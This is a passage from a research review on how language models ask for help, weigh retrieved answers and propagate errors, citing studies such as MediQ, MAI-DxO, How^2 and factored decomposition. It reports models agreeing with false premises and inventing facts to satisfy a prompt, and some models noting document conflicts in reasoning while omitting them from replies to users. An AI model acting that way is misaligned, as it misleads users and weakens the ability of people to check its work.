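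The comparison with retrieval favours MeMo, because its executive model can ask many questions, while the retrieval methods apparently search once and supply up to nine passages. Splitting the question may account for much of the gain. Kang and Li's DeFT-RAG, which puts one small question at a time to a search engine, also did far better on MuSiQue than a single search. Giving MeMo's executive model a search engine in place of the memory model would show how much the memory model contributes. Quek and colleagues also report MeMo's results from its best round of training, which slightly overstates its performance.

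Irrelevant documents hurt MeMo's accuracy less than HippoRAG2's. With Qwen as the executive model, raising the share of irrelevant documents from zero to half of the collection lowered HippoRAG2's score by 6.2 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.2 on MuSiQue. MeMo's score rose by 0.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and fell by 1.8 on MuSiQue. But with no irrelevant documents, HippoRAG2 led on BrowseComp-Plus by 62.3% to 53.7%.

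Adding new documents is harder with a memory model, which needs more training, than with a search index, which can take in a new page at once. Quek and colleagues tried training two memory models on separate halves of NarrativeQA and merging their parameters. This took a third less computing than retraining on everything when the second half arrived, but accuracy with Gemini fell from 53.6% to 34.5%.

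### New knowledge or the same mistakes

MeMo's memory model adds knowledge because it was trained on documents largely outside the executive model's knowledge. A much larger general model can also add knowledge. Background notes by GPT-5 helped Alkiek and colleagues' small models with medical questions that the models had always got wrong. Hovagimian's *Evolve* relies on larger models in the same way.

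Two general models of similar size are less likely to help each other. They have probably learned from many of the same web pages, and if Smith and colleagues are right about rare topics, they will tend to lack the same facts. Suppose each model knows 70 of 100 dates. If their gaps are unrelated, the second can supply about 21 of the 30 dates that the first lacks. If both know the same 65 dates, the second can supply only 5. Their gaps are unlikely to overlap completely, since Gemma learned little from traces of Qwen's mistakes about when to abstain. A developer can measure the overlap by checking how often the second model is right on questions that the first gets wrong.

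Disagreement between two models can expose a guess, just as disagreement between repeated samples from one model can. But the two models may agree on an error that both learned from the web.

Errors can also pass from one model to another within a system. In MeMo, Qwen2.5 32B wrote the questions and answers that trained the memory model. If it misread a document, the memory model learned the mistake. When Qwen2.5 32B also served as the executive model, it may have been especially likely to accept that mistake.

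### Asking a person when stuck

An agent can ask a person for help when its own attempts fail. Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, tested this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. In their agent, a language model makes the plans and a controller moves the character.

The agent may lack a rule or a strategy. Without the rule that mining stone takes a pickaxe, it may try to use its bare hands. Even with the rule and a wooden pickaxe, it may wander the surface and report that it can't find stone, because it lacks the strategy of digging down. Wang and colleagues argue that a game manual could supply the rule but not the strategy, since useful advice depends on where the agent is and what it has tried.

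Their system asks for help in three steps:

1. A program records a failure whenever the agent takes too many steps over part of a task. The agent first tries to correct itself, but after more than three failures in a row the program calls the expert.
2. A separate model questions the expert. It reasons about the problem, asks a question, reads the reply and asks again if something is unclear.
3. The same model turns the replies into a plan, which the program adds to the planning model's instructions. A phrase such as "get out of the desert" can also trigger a ready-made movement.

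The questioning model was not trained on Minecraft. It learned to consult an outside source by training on MuSiQue questions with GRPO, the algorithm used for Search-R1. In the game, a person's replies replace the search results.

Ten people with Minecraft experience each helped with 15 tasks. The table omits the easy tasks because the agent always succeeded on them.

| Help available | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
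|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 10% | – |
| Expert reads the agent's log and gives advice | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| A 7B model questions the expert | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
| A 32B model questions the expert | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the human advice, but how the system obtained and used it also mattered. Having the 32B model ask the expert questions, instead of showing the expert a log, raised success on hard tasks by 14 points and took a quarter as much of the expert's time. The questioning model also wrote the plan, so some of this gain may come from organizing the advice rather than from asking questions.

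Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for missing rules and missing strategies. They conclude that only a human expert can supply the strategies, but they didn't try using another model to answer the questions. Advice to dig down for stone is easy to find online, and a language model could probably give it if asked directly. If so, the agent had the knowledge but didn't use it. The agent did try to correct itself before calling for help, but nothing made it ask itself a specific question, such as where players usually find stone.

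To see how soon an agent should ask for help, they varied how many times it could fail before the program called the expert. When the task was to make a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply. When the task was to make a wooden sword, the agent could fail up to five times without lowering its success rate. The expert's time on the pickaxe never fell much below 50 seconds, however long the agent tried alone.

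### Fewer questions by reusing the answers

An agent that keeps the answers can ask less often. In *How^2*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B make items in a simplified version of Minecraft, where it could ask a teacher questions such as "How do I craft a glass bottle?" The teacher was a program with access to correct plans, and one version used a language model to word them.

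The agent looks for a stored answer before it asks the teacher. In the full method, it also checks whether the stored answer suits its current materials, and asks the teacher if the answer doesn't. Before storing a new answer, it replaces details specific to the current task, such as the slot that holds a log, with general ones, such as the word "log".

The test had 570 tasks but only 107 different items to make, so an answer from one task was often useful in another. The results are averages over four kinds of teacher.

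| Method | Tasks in which the teacher helped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 21% |
| Reuse answers as given | 26% | 40% |
| Reuse generalised answers | 28% | 44% |
| Reuse generalised answers that suit the task | 53% | 50% |
| Ask every time, store nothing | 92% | 54% |

Getting help in 28% of tasks was enough to raise success by 23 points, because each answer could be used in several tasks. Asking for help in nearly all tasks raised success by only another 10 points. These results are a better guide to the value of each intervention than those of the Minecraft study with human experts, which measured the experts' time but not how often they stepped in.

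The best kind of answer depends on whether the agent will reuse it. Exact instructions, such as which slot to move an item from, gave 58% success when the agent asked every time but 32% when it stored and reused them unchanged. With answers that divided the job into general subgoals, success fell only from 56% to 46%. Stored answers also put the agent at a disadvantage on the 100 tasks that were impossible with the materials available, because they came from earlier tasks and couldn't reveal this the way a teacher looking at the current materials could.

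Dagan and colleagues found that the agent succeeded more often when it asked its first question before taking any action. When it waited until it had taken three or more actions, it did worse with most kinds of teacher than an agent with no teacher. This seems to conflict with the policy of waiting for several failures before asking. But agents may ask late mainly on tasks they find hard, so the difficulty of the tasks could explain the lower success. Also, people's time is expensive, which was a reason to wait in the Minecraft study but doesn't apply when a program plays the teacher.

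*KnowPilot* (Xi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reuses a user's feedback in professional writing. It asks the user for the requirements, drafts a document, and records the user's feedback, including direct edits, instructions such as "Add a counter-argument here", and small changes of wording. When the user starts a similar document, the system can add these records to the prompt, so a doctor who has corrected the format of a report once may not need to do so again.

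Many of these corrections concern style, but some supply facts or professional habits that no document contains. With GPT-4o, the system scored 3.44 for content and took a third as long as Co-Storm, an earlier collaborative system that scored 3.42. An ordinary chat took as little time and scored 3.33. Xi and colleagues did not compare the system with and without its stored corrections, so the small advantage may come from its outlines or its document search. The system also has no stored corrections to use for new users.

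### When asking a patient makes the answer worse

Medical diagnosis is a demanding test because often only the patient can supply the most important facts. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from multiple-choice exam questions. It gives a model only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The model can then question a simulated patient, a second model that replies by selecting facts from the full record.

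The design isolates the effect of asking questions by testing the same model on the same cases with and without them. These results are for GPT-3.5, now an old model, on MedQA exam questions.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the exam question and options | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
| The same, with freedom to ask | 42.2% |
| The same, with a separate check of its confidence | 50.2% |
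| The full record | 55.8% |

The missing details were worth 10.2 points. Simply letting GPT-3.5 ask for them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, whereas the best method raised it by 4.6 and so recovered 45% of the loss. (The 22.3% improvement in the abstract is a relative gain over the version with freedom to ask, which did worse than not asking at all.)

One reason for the poor result was that, in most cases, none of the tested models asked anything. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or requested information that the record didn't contain. Removing repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the version that couldn't ask questions. The replies had contained useful facts, but GPT-3.5 used them poorly when they were presented as a dialogue.

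In the best method, the model rates its confidence on a five-point scale and explains the rating. It does this three times and asks another question if the average rating is too low. Explaining the rating improves both the questions and the decision about when to ask them. In one example, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Accuracy was higher when the question writer could see such explanations. However, Li and colleagues tried several confidence thresholds and reported the best one, so a new set of cases might show a smaller gain.

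*MediQ* also lets researchers test the wording and choice of questions in isolation. In *ALFA* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B always decides when to stop asking and gives the final answer, while different models write the questions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the questions.

### MAI-DxO and the comparison with doctors

MAI-DxO, a system from Microsoft, can order tests as well as ask questions. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested the first version on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it.

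A single model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to tests that are poor value, and the fifth checks for errors. Together they decide whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

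In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

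Across all the cases, o3 was right 78.6% of the time alone and 81.9% with the panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the panel cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. Better questions mainly reduced testing for a model as strong as o3, while weaker models gained more accuracy. On the 56 most recent cases, asking one question or ordering one test at a time was as accurate as working in batches, at 83.9%, and cost about a fifth less.

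Microsoft published a larger study in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the same journal, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians, which suggests that its advantage extends beyond medical puzzles to common illnesses.

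The physicians in the 2025 study scored 19.9%, but Nori and colleagues did not let them look anything up, to prevent them from finding the published cases. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the rise to 36%. Neither group fairly represents a hospital. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Science* study, notes that specialists usually handle such hard cases and that the comparison left them out.

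These comparisons don't show what asking contributes, because the physicians also asked questions, averaging 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case in 2025. MAI-DxO's advantage could come from knowing more about rare diseases, choosing better tests or reasoning better from the results. The Chinese report says the study's own data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's commentary, agrees that those models account for most of the improvement.

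The 2025 system has settings that allow a direct comparison of diagnosis with and without questions. In one, it diagnoses from the opening sentences alone, and in another it can ask questions but not order tests. Nori and colleagues show the scores for these settings only on a chart. They do say that models which ordered few tests were right in 30–50% of cases, and those which tested extensively in 70–79%. But the more capable models tended to order more tests, so the gap overstates how much the tests alone improved accuracy. *MediQ* remains the clearer evidence on whether asking helps, although its models are much older.

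### Experts who are always available

Only the Minecraft study with ten players used human answerers. The teachers in *How^2*, the patient in *MediQ* and the gatekeeper for MAI-DxO are programs, which reply immediately and don't tire, so these tests understate the time and effort it takes to ask a person. Even the Minecraft study counts an expert's time only from when the expert starts reading the request. A hard task took about 21 minutes, so a 20-minute wait for the expert to notice the request would nearly double that.

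Simulated experts are also right more often than many real ones would be. Dagan and colleagues assume that their teacher is never wrong. In their main set of tasks, which had less repetition, the teacher's most exact instructions raised success from 20% to 59%. If a teacher were wrong in a fifth of the tasks, and every wrong answer led to failure, success would be about 47%. Reuse would make the problem worse in the set with 107 items, because the agent makes each item about five times on average and its memory has no way to correct a bad recipe.

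Real experts can give correct but incomplete answers. Dagan and colleagues' most humanlike teacher might describe a pattern as "a small V shape" instead of naming the squares. When the agent asked every time, such descriptions lowered its success by 7 to 9 points compared with exact instructions. The Minecraft players' advice was also more useful after a model had asked for details and turned it into a plan.

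A simulated patient can be less helpful than a real one, though. The simulated patient in *MediQ* can't answer a question about travel if the exam record doesn't mention it, while a real patient usually could. It can also make mistakes, since the record supported only 89% of its statements. *MediQ* may therefore understate the value of asking questions, at least for patients who remember their history well.

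Nori and colleagues ran into the same problem with missing findings. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but this hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. They then had the gatekeeper invent realistic results that fit the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 replies, some real and some invented, flagged eight as possible problems, and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

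The invented results may still help the system more than a real test would, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. In one case, the system's first guess was a disease that often raises the level of an antibody called IgG4. The gatekeeper invented a normal level, then invented biopsy and X-ray results that pointed to Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder that was next on the system's list. A reviewer might find each reply fair, but together the replies steered the diagnosis. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and a real laboratory can return an unclear result, so the reported accuracy probably reflects more informative tests than a doctor could count on.

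## Using the answers without spreading their errors

To use an answer well, a model must give it appropriate weight, revise every step that depends on it, and update its final reply to match. Any one of these can fail on its own. Suppose a model drafts a note saying that the Forth Bridge opened in 1889, six years after the Brooklyn Bridge and in the same year as the Eiffel Tower. It then looks up the date with a search engine and gets 1890. It may reject the answer and keep 1889. It may accept 1890 and change "six" to "seven", but leave the claim that the bridge opened in the same year as the Eiffel Tower. Or it may make all the corrections in its reasoning and then send the draft unchanged.

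Thorough revision can also do harm if the answer is wrong. If the draft had been right and the search had returned 1964, the year of the road bridge, a model that revised everything to match that date would have put three errors into a correct note.

### How far to believe an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the right degree of belief. Suppose the only candidates are A (1889) and B (1890). A model is 70% sure of A, then hears B from a source that is right 80% of the time. The source would reply B in 20% of cases if A were true, and in 80% if B were true. The probability of A should therefore fall to

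(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

The model should now prefer B, but with only 63% confidence. With two candidates, it should switch whenever the source's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its original answer. A source that was right 70% of the time would leave the model evenly split between them.

If another source with the same accuracy also gives B, and its errors are independent of the first source's, the probability of A falls to 13%. If the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 37%. A model that counts sources without checking where they got the date will become too confident.

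The calculation also assumes that a source that gets the date wrong always gives the other candidate. If its mistakes were spread evenly over ten wrong years, it would wrongly answer 1890 only 2% of the time, and A would fall to about 6%. So an answer to an open question can be stronger evidence than a yes or no. But mistakes about dates are rarely spread evenly, and 1889 and 1890 are especially easy to confuse.

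### Assurances and alarms

How much a model trusts a source can depend on what the source claims. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied this with models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test pair contained a flawed function and its repaired version. The model saw the code with notes from a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, and had to judge the function vulnerable or safe.

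Some of the notes were false. A false assurance described a safety check that the flawed function didn't have, and a false alarm described a check as missing from the repaired function when it was there. The model could have caught either error by reading the code.

With true notes, DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the flawed functions. False assurances about the same operations cut this to 64%. With false alarms, accuracy on the repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. The model openly disputed the notes in 80% of its answers when they contained false alarms, but in only 28% when they contained false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered the detection rate of four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's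 eleven model configurations.

The DeepSeek model could usually spot the false assurances when a separate prompt asked it to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of them, and 79% of the false alarms. This resembles unused knowledge, since the model could find the error but nothing led it to look. Assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent, whereas one visible check disproves an alarm. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the flawed ones.

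Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose between methods, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be due to chance. A more reliable method was to check each claim in a separate prompt, much as factored Chain-of-Verification does, and then show the model which claims the code contradicted. On functions from 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus gained six points, which was not statistically significant.

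In an earlier round, deleting the refuted claims helped about half as much as showing them with what contradicted them. It did not help to print the line of code that contradicted a false note without asking the model to check anything.

If the same pattern holds for ordinary facts, which Liu and Gao did not test, a reply that confirms a draft needs more checking than one that contradicts it. But a reply such as "yes, 1889" gives the model no obvious reason to check further.

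### When a document contradicts memory

Unlike a code auditor, which can inspect the code itself, a model that reads a passage about a bridge can compare it only with other passages and its own memory, either of which may be wrong.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), a study of multilingual models, defines two rates that show whether a model trusts evidence too much or too little. The stubborn rate is the share of right answers that a model keeps when given false evidence, and the persuasion rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when given true evidence. A model that copied every passage would have a stubborn rate of zero and a persuasion rate of 100%, and a model that ignored every passage would have the reverse.

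How much a model should trust passages over its own knowledge depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts, and has a stubborn rate of 50% and a persuasion rate of 80%. If 90% of the passages are right, it gets about 86 facts right, while a model that copies every passage gets 90. If only half of the passages are right, it gets 61 and the copying model gets 50. Resisting documents therefore helps only when the documents are poor.

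#### Accepting a false passage

Small models often repeat errors from the text they are given. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave versions of Qwen, Phi and Llama passages with a false answer planted in them. When the models answered, they repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time, gave another wrong answer 36.2% of the time, and gave the right answer only 4.3% of the time. With the correct passage, the same models got 53% to 73% of these questions exactly right, but that doesn't show how many they could have answered from memory. Some of the errors probably occurred because the models didn't know the right answer to begin with.

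A model should be less likely to follow a passage that contradicts a fact it knows well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found this tendency in all five models it tested, using a fact's popularity to estimate how well a model knows it. The effect was mostly tiny, because the models followed the passage at least 95% of the time in nearly every group of facts. The exception was Llama, which followed it only 72% of the time on the best-known facts. One earlier study found that models kept to their memory in 47% of conflicts, while another found that they followed the text in 96%. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to how coherent the supplied evidence was.

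Larger models also tend to give way. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), models took the document's answer in most conflicts on every dataset but one. The GPT and Claude models kept to their memory most often. The most common pattern was for a model to adopt the document's answer without ever registering a conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. A user who sees only the reply then has no reason to check the document. (Claude did the opposite, and mentioned conflicts more often to the user than in its reasoning.)

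#### Ignoring a true one

Models can also rely on memory when they should use the text. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to turn data into sentences, using only the data supplied and keeping every value. Some of the values were deliberately false. Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl hadn't been born yet.

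Llama recalled the history correctly but did not follow the instruction. The same habit would be clearly harmful if the supplied value corrected an outdated fact. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between the text and the model's memory lowers performance whenever a task requires knowledge, whichever of the two the model is supposed to rely on. A passage that helps when the model should use the text can distract it when it should use its memory. A prompt that asks a model to use the answers to its verification questions should therefore specify whether those answers override what it remembers.

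Even a model that always follows the text must handle questions the text doesn't answer. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes an experiment in which models labeled the attributes of people described in short texts, some of whom shared a name with a public figure. The models never relied on their memory of the public figure when the text contradicted it, but they often did when the text didn't contain enough evidence. A test that uses only direct contradictions would miss this.

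A model can also be wrong when its memory and the text agree. *IRB* (2026) sorted questions by whether the model had the right knowledge and whether the search had found the right documents. No model was perfect even when both were right. On questions with a false premise, relevant documents seemed to lead models to answer, even when the models could recognise the false premise from memory. Obviously irrelevant documents did less harm because the models disregarded them.

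Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to tell these failures apart in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*. They trained a small model to choose between three verdicts: the passage doesn't help with the question, the answer isn't based on the passage, or neither problem applies. For the first, the system retrieves another passage, and for the second, it generates a new answer. It can repeat this several times, and withhold the answer if no answer passes.

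The training labels miss some errors because an answer counted as ignoring a good passage only if the two had no words in common. If a passage gives 1889 for the end of construction and 1890 for the opening, an answer of "1889" isn't labelled as ignoring the passage, even if the question asked about the opening.

### How one wrong answer reaches the rest

Errors compound in multi-hop questions. If a model gets each of three dependent steps right 90% of the time when its premises are correct, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. To measure how much harm inherited mistakes cause, researchers test the same step twice, once with the correct earlier answers as premises and once with the model's own.

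Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this with 967 four-step questions in *Omanic*. One asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The number of years equals the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael. A model that wrongly multiplies seven by six gets 42, which leads to 1926, the year Fianna Fáil was founded. Because Fianna Fáil is one of the four options, nothing alerts the model to its mistake.

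When models answered without step-by-step reasoning, they got the fourth step wrong 28.3% of the time with correct premises and 33.0% with their own, so most errors at that step did not come from wrong premises. The multiple-choice format probably hides some of the spread of errors, because a model with a wrong premise can still pick the right option and will sometimes detect that its result isn't among the options.

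Gu and colleagues also found that reasoning cannot make up for missing facts. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points on questions where the model could answer all four sub-questions separately, but made no difference where it got three of them wrong. Even with all four facts available, models that answered directly got only about 60% of the full questions right.

Errors spread much further in a medical test without answer options. *ASCENT* (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini form an impression of a patient at each of several steps. At the third step, it scored 0.82 when given the correct impression from the previous step, but 0.03 when given its own. It went wrong at some point in 275 of 305 cases and didn't recover in any of them. o3-mini is an old model, and its score had already dropped from 0.66 to 0.14 at the first step in the comparison, so a newer model might do much better.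 Still, the contrast with Gu and colleagues' result suggests that how much harm an inherited error does depends heavily on the task.

*ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, adds a third condition in which the model gets the whole problem at once. This is useful because breaking up a problem changes its difficulty even if no errors carry over. A model that answers in stages no longer has to plan the whole solution, but it may miss how the parts fit together.

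#### Errors that outlast the task

A wrong answer can spread further if a system saves it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that could consult only a memory shared between several agents. If the memory held one false entry on a subject and no true one, the models could only repeat the false entry or abstain, and they repeated it as fact 97% to 99% of the time.

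With a true entry beside the false one, the models gave only the false value in 15% of tests and both values in another 29%. With three or more false entries beside a true one, they gave only false values in 42% of tests. Storing answers let the Minecraft agents in *How^2* ask many fewer questions, but a store like theirs needs some check on new entries, or at least a record of where each answer came from.

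### Correcting a step without correcting the result

Fixing the first error may not fix the ones that follow. Yu and colleagues analyse a case in which a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. A good method is to find the remainder for each number and multiply those remainders. The model gave 29 instead of 1 for 1024, then got the other three remainders wrong and ended with 27 instead of 3. Correcting only the value for 1024 would leave the other three remainders wrong, along with every product that used them.

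Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such corrections in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using questions about the technical documents that define how the internet works. They edited a model's written reasoning at one of three points and let the model continue from there. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits but reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. In one example, it accepted the correction and dropped a false claim that depended on the error, but then relied on another false claim and still answered wrongly. Early edits changed more of the subsequent reasoning than late ones.

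Lu and colleagues calculated the two percentages on different sets of cases, so Yu and colleagues warn against dividing 22.5 by 71.83 to conclude that an accepted correction works 31% of the time. The experiment shows that accepting a correction is different from recovering the right outcome, but it doesn't show how often one leads to the other.

Rejecting a false premise doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Lu and colleagues also put about three false statements into each question in a set. In the responses that ended in hallucination, the model had corrected or rejected 74% of these statements and adopted 26%. Sometimes it identified a statement as false, then invented further facts to give the answer the question seemed to call for. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to agree with the prompt. A system that checks only whether the model flagged the error would count such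 a response as a success.

### Keeping the sub-answers apart

One way to limit the spread of errors is to answer each sub-question in its own prompt. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies this method for a different purpose, which is to make a model's written reasoning faithful. Faithful reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer, so a person can check the model's work by reading it.

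In their method, factored decomposition, the model first writes a list of sub-questions. It answers those that don't depend on any others, each in a fresh prompt. It then fills those answers into the remaining questions and repeats the process until it has the information it needs. A final prompt combines the results. The researchers compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version that puts all the sub-questions and answers in one prompt.

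The table gives results for a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For the middle column, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning and had the model continue.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
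| Sub-questions in one prompt | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate prompts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate prompts protected the model from the user's suggestion because the model couldn't see the suggestion while answering them. Writing sub-questions without separating the prompts did not protect it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues count a high figure in the middle column as good, since it means that the answer depends on the reasoning. But it also means that errors can spread, because one wrong sub-answer changes the result in a third of cases. The low figure for step-by-step reasoning is not very reassuring either, because a model that ignores a mistake in its own reasoning may also ignore a correction there.

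Answering sub-questions in separate prompts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with step-by-step reasoning. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again unchanged and failed again. Separate prompts also do badly when one answer should affect how the model looks for another. For the couple who may have crossed the Forth Bridge the day after their wedding, "1890" is a precise enough opening date if they married in 1885. If they married in March 1890, the model needs the exact day, but a prompt that doesn't mention the wedding gives it no reason to find out.

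#### Passing on the doubt

Filling an answer into the next question also removes any sign of how sure the model was. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested a method that keeps this information. The model answers each step ten times for every combination of earlier answers that came up, and a program combines the results:

confidence in a final answer = Σ P(earlier answers) × P(final answer given those)

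Suppose the question is who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Asked ten times who the first president was, the model correctly names Sam Nujoma eight times and Hifikepunye Pohamba twice. When told that the first president was Nujoma, it names Pohamba as the successor nine times in ten. When told that it was Pohamba, it always names Hage Geingob. The confidence in Pohamba as the successor is therefore 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the confidence in Geingob is 20%. A system that kept only the most common answer to the first question would put its confidence in Pohamba at 90%.

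Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, supplying the correct sub-questions and the links between them. Given one right and one wrong final answer, the method was more confident in the right one about 80% of the time, compared with 77% for taking the most common answer from ten ordinary step-by-step attempts. When the final answer was wrong, the error began at the step with the lowest confidence in 70% of cases. This helps in deciding which question to ask again, although a random guess would do fairly well on a two-step question.

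Long chains remained a problem. The method scored about three points higher than ordinary reasoning on questions with two or three steps, but about eight points lower on those with four (49.9 against 57.7), on a 100-point scale for overlap with the correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model used wrong intermediate answers as premises for later steps.

The method also requires identifying which steps depend on which. On 446 questions where Llama got some of these links wrong, using its links instead of the correct ones lowered the score from 65.7 to 59.9. When the links were only included in a prompt as background, their accuracy made little difference (62.0 against 62.2), probably because the model hardly used them. Stronger models identify the links more accurately. When asked to write both the steps and the links for four-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 81% of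 the correct links, compared with 34% for Llama 3.1 70B.
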